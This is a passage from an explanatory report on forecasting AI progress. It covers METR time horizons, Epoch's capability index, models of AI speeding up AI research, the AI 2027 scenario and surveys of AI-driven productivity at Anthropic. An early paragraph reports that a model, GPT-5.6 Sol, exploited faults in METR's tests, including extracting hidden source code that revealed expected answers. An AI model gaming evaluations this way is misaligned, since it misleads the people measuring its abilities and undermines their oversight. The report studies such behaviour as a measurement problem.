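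Changing the tasks also changed the trend, even though the AI models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

The larger task set also soon became too easy. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an AI completes nearly every task, METR learns very little about its limits. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

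Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

In November METR published results from new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, though some news reports rounded it up to a working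 week. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the figures for how long people take to do the new tasks are estimates.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the times humans take to complete tasks as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

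If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished sooner than a typical professional, and the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated both recent time horizons and how fast they have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion in the older set of tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best horizons were in that range, may therefore be an effect of the scale. The rise from one hour to 27 hours happened above that range.

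### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *H* after *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would reach that length in about 9 months, roughly September 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would take 18 months, until mid-2028. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in autumn 2028 at the current pace and in mid-2030 at the slower one.

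These dates are for a success rate of 50%, which is too low for most work that nobody checks. Under the example curve with *β* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one two-hundredth. An AI with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 5.4 hours at 80% and 8 minutes at 99%.

| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | Months at a 3.6-month doubling | Months at a 7-month doubling |
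|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| Working month | 80% | 4.9 | 18 | 35 |
| Working month | 99% | 10.3 | 37 | 72 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Working year | 80% | 8.5 | 31 | 60 |
| Working year | 99% | 13.9 | 50 | 97 |

The 99% rows are illustrative, because METR does not report horizons at that success rate. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trend at 50%.

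An error in the starting point affects the forecast dates far less than the doubling time, the success rate and the target do. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, every date forecast at the current pace moves by only about four months.

The target is the hardest of these to justify, because no particular time horizon amounts to AGI. An AI that can finish a month-long software project might be enough to automate much of a company's coding, while one that can finish a year-long project might still be poor at managing people or learning an unfamiliar job. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore needs a separate argument for why a given horizon on METR's tasks would bring about the milestone being forecast.

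The shape of the curve is another assumption. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. But the doubling time has shortened since 2025. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time.

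Extrapolation has worked reasonably well over the past year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By March, when Opus 4.6 had already measured about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

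### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a broader measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because AI models score near zero when it is too hard and near 100% once it is too easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its basic form, the model is

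expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare models that have no test in common.

Measuring AI capability on a single scale makes sense only if benchmarks broadly agree about which models are better, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs that tested different kinds of ability.

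The scale's units are arbitrary; Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

The index can serve as a rough check on METR's result. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would then be 3.2 doublings, or a ninefold increase. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January set, so the index implies a horizon of 21 or 33 hours for Astra, depending on the task set. METR's 27 hours falls between these figures, although the conversion may have changed since the launch.

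Forecasters can also use the index to check whether the pace of progress has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents this as a way to detect when AI research has begun to speed itself up. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index for its November estimate of the company's speed-up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gave models no external tools, though it had little older data for comparison.

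The index also has weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, whereas the time horizon at least has a unit that people understand.

Neither measure divides capability into equal steps, the way degrees Celsius divide temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale does. Under the five-point conversion, a steady rise of ten points a year on the index would be a fourfold rise in the time horizon each year, so the same progress looks linear on one chart and exponential on the other. The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the chosen scale, and a forecaster who extends a straight line assumes that the line will stay straight on that scale.

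### Checkable tasks, real work and judgment

Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and has a definite test of success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when METR scores the whole of the work instead of only what an automatic test can check.

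Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI time horizons are much shorter on real tasks than METR's chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI with extrapolations from the chart. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

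The tasks themselves may explain some of that gap. If one in five of the jobs employees give an AI is impossible or too vague to complete, no AI could reach 80% success at any task length. Critics have raised this problem with Naam, and have suggested that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead of both companies. Even so, a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks clearly doesn't show what an AI can do reliably in an office.

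A constant gap would only delay the forecasts by about a year and a half, the time it takes to make up a factor of 33 to 41 at a 3.6-month doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, forecasts of real work would need a separate trend line with a longer doubling time, though four months of data from one company are not enough to estimate it.

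Judgment is even harder to measure. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This method is much harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

METR now tests both kinds of ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is easy to measure, and on assessing a set of conceptual arguments. In the November results, AI usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation but did worse than them at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable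 Tasks* (2026).

Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that AI falls short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI is improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the results do not show that judgment has stalled. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

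Two verbal ratings a year apart are not enough to extrapolate from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so any date for the automation of AI research is very uncertain. An AI with a month-long time horizon could run experiments for weeks and still need a person to decide which ones are worth running.

### What computing power contributes

The trend also depends on growth in *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

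That estimate implies that growth in compute supplied between a third and a half of past progress. Suppose compute added *c* to the yearly growth of capability, on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms added *a*. To double the total while *c* stays fixed, algorithms must add 2*a* + *c*. This equals 2.5*a* if *c* is half of *a*, which makes compute's share a third, and 3*a* if the two are equal, which makes it half.

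If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the horizon's doubling time would increase from seven months to between 10.5 and 14 months. The horizon would then take 65 to 87 months to reach a working year, instead of 43. The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or shorter, because AI now does some of the research. Compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop, since each larger training run needs more money, chips and electricity.

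The pace could also fall while total compute keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January update, attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small share of their compute, but once it uses a large share, it can grow little faster than total compute. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, though METR's November figures show no sign of this yet.

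In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) judged that AI progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, even after several training runs that used much more compute than GPT-4's and a big expansion of reinforcement learning.

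## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing as it did before. For years, AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips, and AI capability has risen with them. If AI takes over the research, the amount of research will depend on how capable AI is, and capability could rise faster and faster.

The data so far show a change of pace in AI progress but no continuous acceleration. For the three measures that had sped up, Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines predicted it best, ahead of a hyperbola, the curve that runaway feedback would produce. Reasoning models seem to have caused the change, and such a one-off improvement can happen without feedback. But past data cannot show what will happen when AI does most of the research, because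 it has never done so, and some forecasters therefore model the research process itself.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using finished models, which lead to better AI. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and better chips make AI more capable. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

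Each loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, though refinements after training are much quicker. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. New factories take years to build.

The speed of any feedback process depends on both the gain from each round and how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the slower decay of fission products. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a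 second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate feedback in general and does not argue that AI will behave like uranium.

| Loop | What AI must automate | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at chip companies | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
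| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The last column measures *effective compute*, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops. These figures, which they call very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

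The software loop will probably start first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can gather training data from their own researchers. An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop is weak. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and better chips and more factories later restart the acceleration. That would take much longer than a software-only takeoff and would involve factories in several countries, so outsiders would have more warning.

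### A basic model of automated research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show what determines whether software progress keeps accelerating when AI improves AI software. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The example starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

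Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the second takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, even two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

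Economists use a more general equation for the same process:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R^λ

*S* is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures the benefit of adding researchers. If *λ* = 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, while a lower value means researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

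When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as good gives the company twice as much AI labour. In suitable units, the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

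| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | Infinite growth after about 46 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 | Growth slows but never stops |

The 46 months are the sum of the infinite series of shrinking doubling times, 6 / (1 − 0.87), which is about 46 if 0.87 is not rounded. By then, software in the slowing case would still be about 45 times better than at the start, compared with about 200 times better under steady growth.

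Small differences in the exponents change the date greatly. The runaway comes after about 90 months if *λ* − *β* is 0.1, but after about 25 months if it is 0.4. Mowshowitz likewise says of forecasts for 2027 that past observations are noisy and that a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the result greatly.

No real process can follow the accelerating curve to its end, because software cannot become infinitely good. By the end of the second year in the example, software is about 32 times better and a doubling takes only three months, which is as long as it now takes to train one leading model. The curve could continue only if training became faster or developers could improve models without retraining them. Improvements would also become harder to find near the physical limits, so *β* would rise. The assumptions must fail by month 46, so that month is not a forecast of when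 superintelligence will arrive.

### Estimating the returns to research

Forecasters often combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = *λ*/*β*. This is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the example, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8 give *r* = 1.25. But the same *r* can produce different speeds, because the speed depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4, *r* is still 1.25, but the runaway takes 90 months instead of 46.

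Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing improvements in software with growth in the number of human researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Forethought compared a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an *r* of about 4, though it warns that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

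These estimates leave out techniques that developers apply after training, which combine with better training methods, and new abilities, which are often worth more than efficiency. Forethought thinks each of these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden later estimated *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

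Both final ranges include 1, so the evidence is close to neutral on whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, by a participant in Redwood Research's futurism writing programme, notes two weaknesses in the best published work on *r*. The 90% interval includes 1 in every field except satisfiability. The method also does not fully separate cause from effect, since fast progress in a field attracts more researchers. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of about 50% for the software loop seems reasonable given such weak evidence.

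Progress could become very fast even if *r* is below 1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained an AI researcher could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Forethought estimates that this could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in less than a year, even though each doubling took longer than the last. If *r* were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

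### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to a software-only takeoff is that a shortage of chips could limit *R*, the research effort. AI companies need chips to run the experiments that show them which ideas work, so a million AI researchers who share a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing power, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If software doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, AI labour doubles but *R* rises by only 41%. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, the exponent that determines whether doublings get faster or slower falls from 0.2 to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times as long.

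Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Effective computing power for experiments would then also grow with *S*, and the acceleration could return. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, fix bugs before starting and stop each run as soon as the answer is clear.

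This reply works only if researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a new method can work in a small model and fail in a large one. If researchers must test ideas on the biggest model their chips can train, greater efficiency will let them train bigger models but not run more tests.

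Past growth in computing power may also have helped researchers by letting them find, at each new scale, easy improvements that nobody had been able to try before. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of these improvements sooner. Forethought considers the question open, and this possibility is the main reason for lowering *r* to between 0.5 and 2. It is also the point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most.

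*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of a severe bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic still has people doing research and keeps adding chips. A shortage of computing power might appear only when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips.

### Harder ideas and slow training runs

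Ideas could also get harder to find much faster than they have so far. In Yudkowsky's most pessimistic case, each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more work, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one would. Against this case, Yudkowsky points out that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. This is evidence that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve over that range. It is weaker evidence about machines, because evolution and AI researchers search for improvements in very different ways.

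The basic model already uses *β* to account for new ideas getting harder to find, so this objection rules out a software-only takeoff only if *β* is large now or rises soon. Returns must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much. Davidson and colleagues think that limit is far away. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, it will be about 100,000 times less efficient than a human brain, which learns with about 10²⁴. They guess that software could then improve by another ten million times beyond the brain's efficiency. The total trillionfold improvement would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between effective compute and ability holds. They say they are very uncertain about these limits.

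Training time is a more definite constraint. A company must train a new model before a new algorithm can give it a better AI researcher, and if each model took three months to train, progress could not accelerate without limit. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. Companies can also improve a finished model with better tools, better instructions and short periods of extra training. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

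With this delay, takeoff still lasts months even under aggressive assumptions, so Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 applies these ideas to a fictional company, OpenBrain. Early in the story, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. During 2027, AI goes from automating all of OpenBrain's coding to being superintelligent.

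Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, which leaves about a one in five chance that events move faster. The scenario's detail makes it easier to check than a single date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

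However, the AI Futures Project estimated that by November 2026 AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. 凤凰网 reports that the group's reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches this speed-up only around April 2027, about five months later. Even if progress is behind the scenario on average, it seems to be ahead on how much AI speeds up AI research, the feedback that matters most for what happens next.

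### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which the group launched in December 2025, simulates an AI company in which AI gradually takes over the research. The user enters past and expected trends in computing power and human labour, along with estimates of how quickly AI is improving at research. The simulation then repeats a loop in which people and AI write the code for experiments, the experiments lead to better software, and better software and more training compute make the next AI more capable. The group runs the simulation many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates for the Automated Coder, SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence.

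Coding is the first job to automate. The group originally forecast the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon it would need. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to use *coding uplift*, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's central inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. It must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

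Research taste matters more after the Automated Coder arrives. It is the ability to choose promising directions, design useful experiments and interpret the results. The group estimates that a top researcher's taste makes experiments about four times as productive as a median researcher's. SAR requires complete automation of coding and the taste of a top human team. In the simulation, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends heavily on how much taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

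Taste is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. The simulation leaves out AI that designs or builds chips, so it can miss the slower feedback loops and make long takeoffs look more likely than they are. Until August 2026, it also left out the time that retraining takes, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely.

The first version put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* did. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post attributes much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. The evidence from November 2026 suggests those estimates were too low.

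### The November 2026 forecasts

The new forecasts start from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put Anthropic's pace of progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If AI caused only half of the increase, the factor would be 1.45. Public data support the overall increase, but much of the evidence for AI's share is in passages that Anthropic redacted.

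Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI assistance does not directly change. If compute supplied between a third and a half of past progress, as Cotra's estimate implies, progress in algorithms must be about 2 to 2.4 times as fast. Researchers' productivity must increase by even more, because better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour.

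Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this starting point, and other data from Anthropic, into dates for SAR:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs |
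| Extending the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI already helped a year earlier |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated to different degrees | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

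The February date is the earliest partly because the AI Futures Model, unlike most of the other methods, includes further speed-ups as AI automates more research. The date also depends on an unusual set of simulations. Less than three months earlier, the model's estimated chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, so keeping only the simulations that matched it meant discarding at least 96% of them. If the model was wrong for a reason that its inputs can't represent, the remaining simulations will be wrong too. The group looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

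In the typical one of those simulations, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. However, designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than those METR tested. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR arrived later, because the simulations that fit both figures accelerate less sharply.

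The mid-2028 forecast could be too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. But the method also assumes steady exponential growth and leaves out the effect of further automation, which could make the forecast too late.

The six methods share much of their data and come from one group, so they do not independently confirm a date. They do show that a forecast of SAR in 2027 does not depend on the most aggressive simulation. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the same year without assuming any further acceleration, provided research taste keeps improving at its recent rate.

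These results underlie the group's overall forecast of SAR in 2027 and its 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, both assuming no deliberate slowdown. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Given the redacted evidence and the model's recent wrong prediction, Mowshowitz's estimate of somewhat under 50% for SAR in 2027 is at least as easy to defend as the group's forecast.

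### Evidence that would change the odds

A shortage of chips would be the most informative event for judging whether a software-only takeoff is likely. Computing power and research labour are now growing together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to progress. If progress kept accelerating while the supply of chips was close to its limit, labour would be the more likely cause. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* treats this acceleration as strong evidence for such a takeoff. A slowdown during the shortage would be evidence against it. The post gives similar weight to randomised trials of how research labour affects progress.

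The odds would also rise if researchers made important advances with little computing power, for example at universities with only a few chips or at Chinese companies under effective export restrictions. Training methods that researchers develop on small models and then use successfully on large ones would directly weaken the computing-power objection. The objection would look stronger if nearly all important advances came from the companies with the most chips.

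Large gains in coding speed are weaker evidence, because research taste will probably limit progress once AI can write all the code. It is even harder to learn in advance whether ideas will run out. A steady flow of breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would be mild evidence for a software-only takeoff. So would findings from neuroscience that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

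One reader objected that studying human research may reveal little about a takeoff. On this view, a software-only takeoff depends on AI increasing a mental ability that people can hardly increase, such as learning from very few experiments. The returns to human research would not show what happens when that ability starts to grow. The post's author replied that AI researchers will resemble a large human workforce early in a takeoff, especially while people still manage them. Low returns at that stage would make a takeoff less likely to start. The reader's argument still implies that a failure to take off would not rule out a later takeoff, because the next, more capable AI might succeed.

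The author expects some evidence within about a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Much of it will come from inside AI companies, which may keep it secret while they compete. Existing transparency laws mostly do not require them to publish it.

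## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

An AI company's employees will probably be the first people able to notice a takeoff, because they use new models before the public does. Outsiders usually learn about a model when the company releases it, and some models are never released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic therefore relied on a date the public never sees, the day most employees got access to each model. Until that study, most details about the technology had come from the companies themselves (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

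Company figures are easy to misread because they mix up two quantities. *Labour uplift* is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. The *pace of progress* is how fast AI capability improves compared with an earlier period. The pace rises by less than labour uplift because progress also depends on chips. The available evidence, from weakest to strongest, is staff surveys, counts of code, the share of tasks that AI completes, controlled trials, and the rate at which a company's models improve.

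### Surveys and the fourfold claim

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Employees who used the model put their productivity gain at about fourfold on average. In February the median answer had been twofold, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

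Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes several things the fourfold figure could mean. Anthropic might get as much done as if everyone worked four times as fast, including in meetings. It might get as much done as if it had four times as many staff, which is a much smaller gain because extra people cannot speed up steps that have to happen in order. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, although some of it was only worth doing because AI made it quick. Or AI might have done three quarters of the work, as measured by something like lines of code.

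Redwood Research guessed that the true gain in everyone's working speed was about 1.55 times, not fourfold, and thought that well-informed Anthropic staff would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it had believed the fourfold figure, it would have shortened its median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3.

Anthropic observed a fourfold uplift from AI but said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress. It said a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Taken literally, that means a fortyfold uplift, which Redwood Research thinks is far more than a doubling requires. Outsiders could not resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic published almost nothing about what it had asked its staff or how long they spent answering.

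METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model being assessed posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of other evidence.

Surveys are cheap to run, and some questions are hard to study any other way. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of their work, but warned that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately.

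### Eight times as much code

Code leaves a record, so counting it does not depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a personal estimate that some colleagues dispute, worked out what this implies for research. Kwa's basic model is

*Y* = *C*^β · *N*^(1−β),

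where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else researchers produce, such as ideas and experimental designs, and *β* is the share of their time that they spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With *β* = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8.

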